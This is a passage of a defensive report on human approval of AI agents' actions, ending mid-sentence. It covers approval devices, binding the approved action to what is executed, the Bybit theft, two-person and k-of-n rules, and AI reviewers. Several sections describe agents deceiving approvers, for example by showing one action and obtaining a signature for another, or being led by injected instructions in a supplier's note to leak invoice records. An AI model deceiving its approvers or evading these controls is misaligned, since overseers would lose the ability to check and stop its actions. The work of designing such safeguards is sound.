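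Fingerprint readers built into laptops have the same limitation. *Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows* (da Silva, 2026) describes how the company Tempo requires a reviewer's fingerprint on their Mac before a code change can go ahead. The signing key cannot leave the Mac's security chip, and it stops working if anyone changes the enrolled fingerprints. This defeats malware that has stolen only a login. However, the Mac itself displays the prompt, and the signature covers a request number instead of the text on the screen. An agent with full control of the Mac could show the reviewer one change and obtain approval for another.

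### Turning a phone into an approval device

Countersign was built to show that an ordinary phone can provide the strong guarantee. An Android phone creates a signing key in its secure hardware at registration. A certificate that traces back to Google shows the service that the key cannot leave the phone and that every use requires a fingerprint or similar check. Google also confirms that the app is genuine and the operating system unmodified.

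To approve an action, the person reads its text on the phone and scans a fingerprint. The phone then signs the exact text on the screen. The app blocks other apps from drawing over the request and gets a new confirmation from Google for each approval. An agent running on the same phone might read the request, but it could not supply the fingerprint.

The core of the system is about 1,000 lines of code for the server and 150 for each app, so a capable security team could build something similar. Breckenridge and colleagues tested it end to end on a Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex wallet. They checked whether the system works, not whether users notice harmful requests.

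The main weakness is the phone's operating system. The secure hardware can confirm that a finger matched but not what was on the screen, so malware that controls the whole phone could show one action and get a signature for another. Android once prevented this with a feature in which secure hardware drew the prompt and signed what it had drawn. Android deprecated the feature because few developers adopted it and it took a lot of work to maintain.

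Google's confirmation also may miss an attack that happens after the phone starts, because Android checks its system only at startup. Apple provides less evidence. Its service does not show whether someone has removed the phone's built-in restrictions, and it cannot confirm that the signing key requires a face or fingerprint.

The Ledger version avoids these problems because an agent cannot run code on the wallet, but it needs the purpose-built app, and no app that Ledger ships does the same job. None of the versions lets the owner back up the signing key, because a backup could be given to an agent. Someone who loses the device has to register a new one.

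### Which device for which action

The right device depends on the action's level and on whether the agent could alter the screen where the approver reads the request. The recommendations below are judgements based on the device analysis.

| Level and situation | Device that suffices | What else to require |
|---|---|---|
| Remote approval | Push-approval app on a separate phone | No fallback to codes the agent can read |
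| One person present, request shown on a machine the agent cannot reach | Security key with a PIN or fingerprint | Attestation, verification set to "required", one touch per action |
| One person present, request shown on a machine the agent uses | Card reader, or any device with the strong guarantee | The approver reads the details on the device itself |
| Two or more people present | A device with the strong guarantee for each person | Different makers if possible, so that one flaw does not affect both |

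For a single approver, the weak guarantee is enough if the organization trusts that person not to hand the device to the agent. The two-person level covers actions such as exporting model weights, where the organization should not have to rely on that trust.

A plain security key can also suffice if the service limits what the key can authorize. If an engineer's key can only mute an alert for an hour while the log keeps recording, an agent that shows the engineer a false screen can gain only a muted alert. The same key should not authorize deleting the log.

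Few organizations can buy a device with the strong guarantee and use it for agent approvals right away. For now, the rest could reserve a laptop for approvals, keep agents and email off it, and use it with a security key. The server should accept approvals only from that laptop, because the key's signature does not show which screen the approver was reading.

The rule should name the properties a device needs instead of a brand. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) does this for agents' keys, with policies such as "publishing requires AL2 and human approval", where AL2 means that dedicated secure hardware holds the agent's key. But the human approver uses an ordinary passkey, which may be copyable and need not show the action being approved. A policy should be at least as specific about the approver's device as about the agent's.

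Registering or replacing a device amounts to changing the approver list, so it needs the same level of authorization as the most serious action the device can approve. The new keyholder should register the device in person, on a machine that has never run an agent, so that no agent can enrol its own key instead.

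## Showing the approver exactly what will be done

Even when the right person uses the right device, they can authorize the wrong action. The approver reads a description on a screen, the device signs a string of bytes, and separate software later carries out an action. If the description, the bytes and the action don't all come from a single record, the approver may read about one payment and sign for another. Action binding ties the three together, and it has to run in software that the agent cannot alter.

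### From request to execution

In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill built a working version of this design, which follows earlier proposals from Microsoft and others. It has five steps:

1. A gateway, which is a program on a machine the agent cannot reach, rewrites the agent's request in a standard form. The form has a fixed set of fields and one way to write each value, and the gateway rejects any field it doesn't recognize.
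2. The gateway stores the form and computes its digest.
3. The gateway writes the approval screen from the stored form, not from the agent's description of what it is doing.
4. The approver's device signs the digest, together with a random number and an identifier for this request.
5. The gateway checks the signature and carries out the stored action, once, before the approval expires.

Suppose an agent asks to pay $18,400 to a supplier called Northfield Castings on 4 January 2027.

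| | Stored form | Approval screen |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | 40718823 | Northfield Castings, account 40718823, last paid 3 December 2026 |
| Amount | 18400.00 USD | $18,400.00 |
| Date | 2027-01-04 | Monday 4 January 2027 |
| Approval expires | 2026-12-07 15:30 | Today at 15:30 |

A standard form is needed because people write the same thing in different ways. "4/1/27" means 4 January in London and 1 April in New York. The gateway looks up the supplier's name in the company's own records because an agent could put any name beside any account number.

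The approver does not have to read the digest. If the agent later asks the gateway to pay $81,400, or to pay today, the new request produces a different digest and the gateway refuses it. If the agent submits the approved payment twice, the gateway sends it once. An ordinary passkey can provide the signature, because the gateway can put the digest into the challenge it signs. Binding therefore needs no special hardware, although the approver still needs a trusted display.

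Circumstances can change between approval and execution even if the payment doesn't; for example, a colleague might pay the same invoice by hand. The design in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties the approval to the state of the records when the person gave it, so a relevant change cancels the approval. The system marks the approval as used before the first irreversible step, which prevents a retry after a dropped connection from paying twice.

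Many agent products lack this protection. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten of the programs that run agents' tool calls and could measure binding in eight. In four of those, the action could change after the person approved it. None of the ten produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. The protection need not add much delay, since the gateway that Kodathala and colleagues built took about 3.5 milliseconds to process a request and hold it for approval.

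A computer-checked proof also shows that nobody can substitute a different action if the approver decides from the trusted part of the screen, only the approver can register the first device, and the software that draws the screen displays the action accurately. An auditor with a valid signature therefore knows what the device signed, but has to trust that the software showed the person the same action.

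### The European rule for payments

European banks already have to bind approvals in this way. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) calls the requirement "dynamic linking". When a customer makes an online payment that needs the full identity check, the bank must make them aware of the amount and the payee. The authentication code must be specific to both, and any change to either makes it invalid. The bank may accept each code only once, and it must protect what the customer sees from being altered throughout the process.

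The regulation lets banks choose the technology. The European Banking Authority has confirmed that the code need not be computed on the payer's device. The EU is replacing the underlying payment laws. Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council adopted its position on 29 October and that Parliament had yet to vote, so the existing rule remained in force in early November.

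The rule is a good precedent, but amount and payee are not enough for most of what agents do. An email, for example, may do harm through its text or an extra recipient. In one simulation by Kodathala and colleagues, a screen showing only the payee and amount let through 20% of attacks, compared with 6% for a screen showing the full details. An organization that extends the rule to emails, files or permissions should tie the approval to every detail of the action, then decide which details the approver needs to see.

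### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers (*North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack*, 2025). Bybit had kept the money in an offline wallet and required at least three people to sign each transfer (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, 2025).

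The Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist* explains that intruders had altered the web page of an outside service that Bybit used to approve transfers. The page showed the signers a routine transfer between the company's own wallets, but the transaction they approved gave the money to the thieves. The signatures were genuine and matched the transaction that went through. Adding signers would not have fixed the problem if they had read the same page.

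The signers also had a hardware wallet with its own screen. An investigator quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* said that they approved the transaction without verifying its full details on that screen. *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, argues that the wallet displayed the data correctly but in a form that people cannot read. The post shows a hardware wallet prompting its owner to check the 54th field of a similar transaction, with more fields to follow. It would be unfair to call the signers careless, because a trusted display is of little use if the approver can't interpret the data it shows.

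The industry's main response has been to make these screens readable. *Clear Signing* (Bruikman, 2026) describes an open standard that the Ethereum Foundation and several wallet makers launched in May. Developers write plain descriptions of what their transactions do, independent reviewers check them, and each wallet decides whose descriptions to trust. The forum post proposes a stricter method, in which the owner signs the description together with the data. The program that receives the transaction then works out the correct description itself and rejects the transaction if the two don't match.

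Critics on the forum replied that a short description can leave out important consequences and make a fraud more convincing. Both methods depend on whoever writes the program that turns data into words. An organization that builds a gateway for agents has the same problem, so two engineers need to review the code that produces the approval screen as closely as they review the rest of the gate.

The Wilson Center also recommends delaying large withdrawals. A delay can help even when every approver has been deceived, because someone can still compare the pending transaction with the intended one before the money leaves. An hour's delay and a check by separate software would add little burden to rare, non-urgent actions that need two people.

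### Tests with automated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues measured how much a trusted screen helps, using 15 language models as approvers instead of people. They gave the models 23 harmful and 11 harmless requests. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw the trusted screen.

The models also refused 16% of the harmless requests when shown the trusted screen, but none when shown the agent's description. Most of these refusals occurred because the test messages contained placeholder text, which the models took for a mistake. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. The 98% is encouraging for companies that use a model as an automated check, but it doesn't predict how a busy manager would perform.

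The researchers also wrote simple programs to simulate different kinds of approver. In tests where the agent gave a false account of its action, 54% of attacks succeeded if the approver saw only that account. The trusted screen cut this to 3% for an approver that compared the screen with the task. For an approver that accepted the agent's explanation whenever it appeared, the screen made no difference until the researchers removed the explanation, which cut the rate to 5%. The explanation did not sway the language models, but it might sway people, so it is safer to leave it off the screen or put it behind a button labelled as the agent's own words.

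None of the tests involved tampering with the screen of the agent's own machine, so a second device showed no measurable benefit over a trusted screen there. A second device still does not replace binding the action and displaying it clearly.

A screen can show a command accurately and still leave out its effects. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers for coding agents on tasks where the harm often wasn't visible in the command's text. With no approval at all, 19.7% of tasks ended in harm. Approvers that judged the command's text reduced this only slightly, to between 14.8% and 18.8%, while one that also received a report of the command's effects reduced it to 6.7%. When dangerous tasks were compared with safe versions of them, the approver with the report blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the safe ones. Without the report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of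 the safe commands.

People have the same difficulty with commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it authorizes whatever code the script contains. The stored form should therefore include a digest of the script, so nobody can change the script after approval. The screen should show what the script will do.

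### A harmless step that completes a forbidden series

A screen can show every detail of an action accurately and still hide the harm, because the harm may depend on earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's instruction.

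The researchers tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Approval screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
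| The same facts, with the consequence assembled | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen stated the consequence in one place, that the attachment came from raw invoice records and would go to the auditor, and linked this to the supporting log entries. It contained no extra facts. Volunteers decided about five seconds faster than with the full log. They also approved fewer harmful requests, but that difference is uncertain. After adjustment it was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The benefit of giving people the evidence at all is much clearer than the benefit of arranging it well.

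The best screen took about 17 seconds longer per request than the short description. That adds less than six minutes a day for 20 requests but almost five hours for 1,000, so such screens are practical only if an organization sends few actions to a person. The volunteers' sessions lasted about 20 minutes, so they felt little of the fatigue that builds up over a working day. Half the requests they saw were harmful, far more than a real approver would see. Even so, they approved nearly a quarter of the harmful requests with the best screen.

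Stating the consequence in one sentence did not help when the harm depended on several linked steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the two screens that showed the most information. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short for these cases and that a diagram or a step-by-step account might work better.

The statement of the consequence also has to be correct. The software that produced it recorded which files the agent had built from which others. In a separate test without volunteers, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. It detected 86% of those that built up over several steps, but only 64% when parts of the record were missing. Nobody has tested whether approvers notice when the statement is wrong.

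The same software can block an action without asking anyone. With one small language model as the agent, automatic blocking reduced the number of attacks that ended in a forbidden action from 52 of 120 to 6. The number of harmless tasks completed fell from 104 to 100. It makes sense to let software block clear violations and to ask a person about cases where the record is incomplete, marking which evidence is missing.

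### What the screen should contain

These results support putting the following on the approval screen, although nobody has tested this exact list:

- what will change, and in whose account or system
- every recipient, payee or destination, with a mark beside any that is new
- the amount, and the running total against its limit
- the user's original instruction, word for word, including anything it forbids
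- where the money, file or data came from, with links to the log
- whether anyone can undo the action, and when the approval expires
- anything the software could not establish

A small device may have room to show only the payee, amount and date. That can be enough for a payment to a known supplier, but an action that can't be judged without its history needs a phone or laptop used only for approvals.

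Engineers can test an approval screen by changing one field of the stored action and checking that the display changes too. If two different actions produce the same screen, the approver cannot tell them apart. Kodathala and colleagues ran an automated version of this test on their gateway.

### Actions that do not fit on a screen

A digest can cover more data than a person can read. European rules tie the approval of a batch of payments to the total amount and the specified payees. A question submitted to the European Banking Authority pointed out that one batch might contain thousands of account numbers.

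For a monthly payroll, software can compare the batch with the previous month's and show only the differences. An approver can investigate 12 new employees and four changed bank accounts in a few minutes, while the digest still covers all 3,000 payments. This works because last month's payroll is a reliable guide to this month's.

A large code change takes too long to read at the moment of approval. If two engineers can read 2,000 lines a day, they would need 20 working days to read a change of 40,000 lines. A summary from the agent would leave the approver relying on the agent's own description. Reviewers therefore have to read the change in parts before the approval and sign the version they read. The final screen can then show who reviewed each part, which tests passed on a machine the agent does not control, and whether the version awaiting release is the one the reviewers signed. An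 approver can check this in minutes, but it confirms only that the review took place, not that the code is safe.

Nobody can predict exactly what a model will learn in a training run. An approver can judge only the limits of the run, such as its budget, its data and the systems it may connect to. The finished model therefore needs its own approval before anyone uses it. The log should record what the approver could judge, for example "approved up to $2 million of computing on this data", so that nobody later mistakes approval of the run for approval of the model.

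## How many people must agree, and who they should be

In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, volunteers approved 24.2% of the harmful requests even with the best approval screen. A second approver may catch some of those, and may also stop a first approver who is dishonest or under threat. Both benefits require a second person who can notice what the first one missed and is willing to refuse.

### The Air Force's version of the rule

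The U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) sets out a two-person rule for work on nuclear weapons and their critical components. Each member of a team must:

- hold certification from a programme that screens staff for reliability
- know the safety and security requirements of the particular task
- be able to detect a wrong or unauthorized act promptly
- have completed the relevant training
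- have the task as an assigned duty.

Some areas are "no-lone zones", where at least two authorized people must be present during any task. A violation occurs as soon as one person has an opportunity to tamper alone, even if they touch nothing. Two people who hold only interim certification may not form a team. Staff who control entry to a zone must also work in pairs, and none of them may count as the partner of someone inside. A full team must escort any visitor who doesn't qualify. Team members must act immediately to stop a wrong act.

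Engineers can build part of the two-person rule into the equipment. *Two-man rule* (Wellerstein, 2018) notes that the two launch switches in Titan II missile silos were too far apart for one person to turn both.

The Air Force requires competence and observation as well as two signatures, so approval software that only counts two clicks leaves out most of what the Air Force requires. A company can copy the stricter parts. For an export of model weights, both approvers should know which destinations are legitimate, and neither should be able to use the export system alone. Two new recruits should not approve an export together, and the administrator who maintains the approver list should not be an approver. An alarm should go off whenever one account has enough access to complete an export alone, even if no data leaves.

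### What a second reviewer adds

If a reviewer misses a harmful request with probability *m*, two reviewers who err independently both miss it with probability *m*². Two such reviewers who each miss 24.2% of harmful requests would both miss 5.9% of them.

Real reviewers rarely err independently. They may read the same misleading screen, trust the same colleague or be tired at the end of the same shift. If a share *b* of each reviewer's misses has a cause that affects both, the pair misses about

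*b* × *m* + ((1 − *b*) × *m*)².

The first part covers the misses they share, and the second covers separate mistakes that happen to coincide. The table uses *m* = 0.242 and assumed values of *b*.

| Reviewers | *b* | Harmful requests that all of them miss |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 0 | 5.9% |
| Two | 0.3 | 10.1% |
| Three | 0.3 | 7.7% |
| Any number | 0.3 | At least 7.3% |
| Two | 0.1 | 7.2% |

If 30% of reviewers' misses have a common cause, adding more reviewers can't match two reviewers for whom that share is only 10%. Giving the second reviewer a different source of information is therefore likely to help more than adding a third who reads the same page.

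A second reviewer also adds little if neither is paying attention. Suppose each misses 86.4% of harmful requests, a rate from the work on approval fatigue discussed later. Even if their errors are independent, 74.6% of harmful requests get past both, so two reviewers stop only about one in four.

The shortcut with *b* breaks down when misses are this common. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an exact formula based on *ρ*, the correlation between two reviewers' errors. For two equally accurate reviewers, the share that both miss is

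*m*² + *ρ* × *m* × (1 − *m*).

With *ρ* at 0.3, the two inattentive reviewers miss 78.2%. The formula also helps an organization choose between more accurate reviewers and reviewers who make different mistakes. If each reviewer misses 24.2% and *ρ* is 0.36, the pair misses 12.5%. Lowering *ρ* to 0.26 reduces that to 10.6%. Halving each reviewer's miss rate instead reduces it to 5.3%.

### Any three of seven

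If two named people must both approve, the action has to wait whenever either is ill or on a plane. A k-of-n rule avoids this by naming n people and requiring only k of them to approve. The table assumes that each keyholder is available 80% of the time, has a 5% chance of being corrupt, misses 24.2% of harmful requests, and is independent of the others in all three respects.

| Rule | Enough people available | Enough people corrupt | Harmful request passes if one refusal stops it | Harmful request passes if refusals don't count |
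|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-2 | 64% | 0.25% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 2-of-3 | 89.6% | 0.73% | 5.9% | 14.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 94.2% | 0.12% | 1.4% | 9.5% |
| 3-of-7 | 99.5% | 0.38% | 1.4% | 22.7% |

Requiring 3 of 7 keyholders instead of 2 of 2 makes it far easier to assemble enough of them, but slightly raises the chance that enough of them are corrupt. A 3-of-5 rule is better than 2-of-2 on both measures.

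The last two columns show that requiring three approvals is a much weaker safeguard when a request can pass despite refusals. If the system asks three keyholders and a single refusal stops the request, a harmful request passes 1.4% of the time. If the system asks all seven and any three approvals are enough, the figure is 22.7%, because four people can refuse without stopping the request. An agent that can choose whom to ask, or ask someone else after a refusal, benefits from the weaker rule. The approval system should therefore choose the keyholders itself, and any refusal should suspend the request until someone has looked into the reason.

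The assumption that keyholders are independent is again doubtful. Seven keyholders from one team may all travel to the same conference, and a manager who can pressure one of them can probably pressure three.

### Splitting a secret so that no one holds it

An organization can enforce a *k*-of-*n* rule by having a server count signatures, but whoever controls the server can then change the count. The organization can instead split the secret key so that no one can use it until *k* keyholders combine their shares.

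The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for splitting a secret among several people in 1979. When two people must agree, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. The system picks the line's slope at random and gives each keyholder one point on the line. Any two keyholders can then combine their points to draw the line and read off the secret.

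A small example shows why a keyholder with only one point learns nothing about the secret. Suppose the secret is 7, the slope is 4, and numbers wrap round to 0 at 11, like hours on a clock. The keyholder at position 1 receives 7 + 4 = 11, which wraps to 0. The keyholder at position 2 receives 7 + 8 = 15, which wraps to 4. Together they can see that the line rises by 4 at each step, so its value at position 0 is 0 − 4 = −4, which wraps to 7, the secret. The first keyholder alone knows only that the line passes through 0 at position 1. Each of the eleven possible secrets has exactly one slope that fits this point, so no secret is more likely than any other.

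For a 3-of-7 rule, the system uses a curve that takes three points to determine. Two keyholders who pool their shares still learn nothing about the secret.

When the keyholders combine their shares, the whole key exists on one machine, and anyone who controls that machine can copy the key and later use it alone. A hardware security module reduces this risk by rebuilding the key inside tamper-resistant hardware. Some signature schemes avoid the problem by having each keyholder's device compute part of the signature, so the whole key never exists in one place.

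Keyholders who share a split key still need a trusted display and action binding. After a keyholder leaves, their share still works with the other old shares, so the organization has to either issue new shares and destroy the old set, or replace the key.

### What hospitals have learned about second checks

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain drugs before a patient receives them. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications with one nurse checking and 2.12 with two. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the second nurse prevented 29% of the errors that would have got past the first. An independent and attentive checker ought to prevent a much larger share.

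The wider evidence is no stronger. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) reviewed thirteen studies, but only three were of good quality. One of the three found fewer errors with double-checking, another found no association, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the thirteen studies measured changes in harm to patients.

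*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), a study of a children's hospital, suggests why the results are so weak. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these, and nurses did some form of check on nearly all of them. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by announcing the answer before the second nurse had worked it out. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, and took an average of 6.4 minutes each.

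The odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to do a check that policy did not require. Nurses may check more carefully when they have a reason to worry, or the doses they chose to check may have differed in other ways. The study cannot separate these explanations, and it included too few independent checks (36) to show how well independence works.

*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies. Ten examined why nurses do the second check properly or skip it, and four examined ways to improve compliance. Nurses commonly skipped or rushed the check because they were interrupted, had a heavy workload, had no colleague available or believed it was unnecessary. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior's work. The review recommends reserving independent checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

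The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* defends the judicious use of independent checks. This is reasonable because most of the evidence concerns checks that weren't independent. For agents, this means the second approver should see the request and record an answer before learning what the first decided. The agent should not be able to tell the second person that a colleague has already approved.

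### Bribes and threats

Requiring two people to agree helps catch mistakes and makes bribery harder. Anti-corruption bodies recommend the "four eyes" principle, under which at least two officials must handle a decision, because a briber then has to win over both.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this with 192 participants, who played a bribery game for small sums. One player could offer a bribe, and an official could accept it and return a favour that cost the public more than the pair gained. In some versions, two officials decided together. If they still disagreed after a minute of text chat and a second vote, the honest choice stood, so either official could block a corrupt one.

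Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. When two officials both had to agree, the deals succeeded 47% of the time if each received a full bribe and 42% if they split one. Had the two decided independently, both would have agreed about 6% of the time. Adding the second official made corruption more common because the two could work out together how to profit from it. In their messages, arguments about profit displaced arguments about the harm to others.

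*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) also found more corruption among groups than individuals, in China and Germany. Other set-ups gave different results. In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), two people on the briber's side had to agree. This had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. In another laboratory game, adding a second official reduced corruption until the experimenters also added a go-between who knew the smallest bribe the officials would accept.

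These rates come from students who were playing for a few euros with no risk of prison, so they are weak evidence of how bank managers or security engineers would behave. They still undermine the assumption that two people are automatically more honest than one. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, by Leib, Köbis and colleagues, combined results from 10,923 participants in tasks where people could lie together. Leib explains that dishonesty spreads between partners, and that groups are more honest when they believe their lies harm someone. An approval screen could therefore name the people who would bear the loss, and managers should deal with small breaches early.

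A two-person check can fail even when both people are honest. In 2004, thieves stole £26 million from the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, whose vault opened only if two managers worked together. According to Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, the thieves kidnapped both managers' families and forced the managers to help. Bunn and Sagan also report that conspiracies of several insiders made up about 10% of the crimes in one database, so a check designed to stop only a lone insider leaves a gap.

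### When more guards mean less security

After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more guards at US nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that this could backfire. Norman (2004) summarizes Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less*. One event may disable all the protections. People may check less carefully because they expect others to check. They may also take more risks because they feel safer.

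Norman illustrates the second reason with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which more than 100 people had helped review. It crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed its switches upside down. A fourth problem, Norman adds, is that dedicated employees get round any security measure that stops them doing their jobs. In an approval system, a helpful keyholder might lend a colleague their device and PIN before going on holiday.

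The size of these effects is much less certain. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines one of Sagan's models, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each extra guard makes every member of the force 15 percentage points less effective. In that model, two guards are the most effective, at 84%, and six are useless. Bunn then changed the model so that each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level. The force's effectiveness then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never falls to zero. With a 5% reduction, it approaches 100%.

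No public data showed which curve was right. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but the support came from a simulation built on those same hypotheses. Bunn suggested measuring guard forces of different sizes in mock attacks. An organization could similarly test approvers alone, in pairs and in threes on the same set of requests.

Bunn also points out that a larger staff can make a two-person rule possible. A company with two qualified keyholders should train more before it requires a third signature, because a requirement that people cannot meet on an ordinary working day will push them towards sharing PINs.

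### The NSA after Snowden

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator at the US National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists classified documents from the agency. Soon afterwards, the NSA's director told Congress that the agency would introduce a two-person rule for system administrators. Part of the resulting programme required two people for access to data centres and machine rooms.

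The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) examined seven of the 40 Secure-the-Net measures. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reported after the audit was declassified that the NSA had fully or partly implemented four of the seven, including the two-person access rule, which was only partly in place. Auditors visited four sites and found unlocked server racks and other sensitive equipment at three. The NSA also had no guidance on managing keys.

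The NSA recorded its effort to reduce the number of privileged users as complete in July 2013. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General reported that the agency had no evidence of a reduction and that the number rose steadily after staff began re-enrolling. The NSA replied that it had acted urgently after the leak and made extensive progress in a short time.

The published parts of the audit show how far the NSA had implemented the rule, but not how many thefts it prevented. Requiring two people to enter a machine room also doesn't stop one administrator from copying data at a desk. Anyone introducing a similar rule for agents should try to complete the action with one person's access, from every system that can reach it, before recording the rule as fully implemented.

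### Choosing the two people

The two approvers should report to different managers, and neither manager should need the action to go ahead. For a model release, one approver could come from the product team and the other from security, as long as the head of product does not decide the security engineer's bonus. A small firm could ask its outside accountant or a board member to be the second approver for payments.

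The two approvers should also use separate sources of information. For example, one of them could phone the supplier about a change of bank details. But both should judge the whole action, as the Air Force requires. If one judges only the cost and the other only the technical risk, only one person checks each part.

Approvers can refuse freely only if refusing is easy and safe. A refusal should stop the action without further argument, and nobody with an interest in the outcome should see who refused. The organization should also review how often each approver refuses. If someone has approved 300 requests in a row, the requests may all have been good, but the organization should check.

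To guard against threats like those in the Northern Bank robbery, the system can choose two keyholders at random from a larger group shortly before each approval, so that a criminal doesn't know whom to threaten. Each device can also accept a second PIN that appears to approve the action but holds it and alerts security. These recommendations are judgements, because none of the studies above tested them for agent approvals.

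For most actions at the top level, two well-chosen people are enough. A third is worth adding if they have information or independence the first two lack.

### Whether an AI reviewer can be one of the two

An AI reviewer works at night, does not get bored and has no career to protect. It may also be more accurate than a person, since the models in Kodathala and colleagues' tests refused 98% of harmful requests when shown a trusted screen. If a model missed 10% of harmful requests in real use, and erred independently of a person who misses 24.2%, together they would miss 2.4%. That is less than half the 5.9% that two such people would miss.

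The evidence suggests that AI models' errors are not independent, even when the models come from different families. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 models on true and false statements. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, choosing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose slightly. The paper also cites a finding that a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

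Better models may still make the same mistakes as each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between accurate models, and between models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. An AI reviewer may therefore make the same mistake about a task as the agent whose request it reviews. These papers compare models with other models, so they don't show how often a person and a model would miss the same harmful request.

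A more serious objection to giving an AI reviewer a vote is that an engineer who can edit its instructions can give one approval in person and make the reviewer give the other. The prompt injection that compromises the agent may also compromise the reviewer. And an AI reviewer's approval is not evidence that a second person was present.

An AI reviewer should therefore be able to block a request, but its approval should not count as one of the two required. If two people together miss 10.1% of harmful requests and a model independently misses 10%, about 1% get past all three. The model will also block some harmless requests, so a keyholder who has not already approved the request should be able to overrule it. The two who approved it will be inclined to think the model is wrong.

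If only one qualified person is available, adding an AI reviewer is better than relying on that person alone. The log should still record one human approval, and an action that requires two people should wait until a second is available.

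## Key ceremonies, emergencies and missing keyholders

An organization that requires several people to authorize an action has to plan how they will meet and decide what happens if they can't. The operator of the key that secures the internet's domain names has had to do both since 2010. It publishes scripts, logs and camera footage, so outsiders can see how its key ceremonies work and how some have gone wrong.

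### What the key protects

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root zone, a file at the top of the system, lists who runs .com, .org and every other top-level domain. Someone who could forge entries in this file could send people to fake websites, so digital signatures protect it. Many resolvers, the servers that look up names for other computers, check these signatures.

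Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone, signs the file with a working key. IANA, the part of the non-profit ICANN that manages the root zone, holds a master key that signs only the working keys. A resolver that already trusts the master key can check everything below it.

*Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (CircleID, 2023) explains that Verisign sends IANA a request a month or two before each ceremony. The request contains the public keys for the next quarter, which Verisign divides into ten-day slots. One afternoon's ceremony therefore covers three months of signing, and no keyholder has to be present for the daily work.

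### An afternoon in August 2026

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) records the ceremony of 12 August in El Segundo, California. IANA planned four hours for it and kept the next day free as a backup. IANA also has an equivalent site in Culpeper, Virginia, and uses the two about equally.

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles for a key ceremony. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness open the safe room together. Two safe controllers open one safe each. The other three people are "crypto officers", keyholders with no affiliation with IANA, ICANN or Verisign, and can be any three of the site's seven. IANA chose these numbers to keep the chance that a dishonest group could act below one in a million, assuming each person independently has a 5% chance of being dishonest.

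One safe holds the hardware security modules (HSMs) and a laptop. The other contains deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate an HSM, and each crypto officer keeps the metal key to one box. The ceremony runs roughly as follows:

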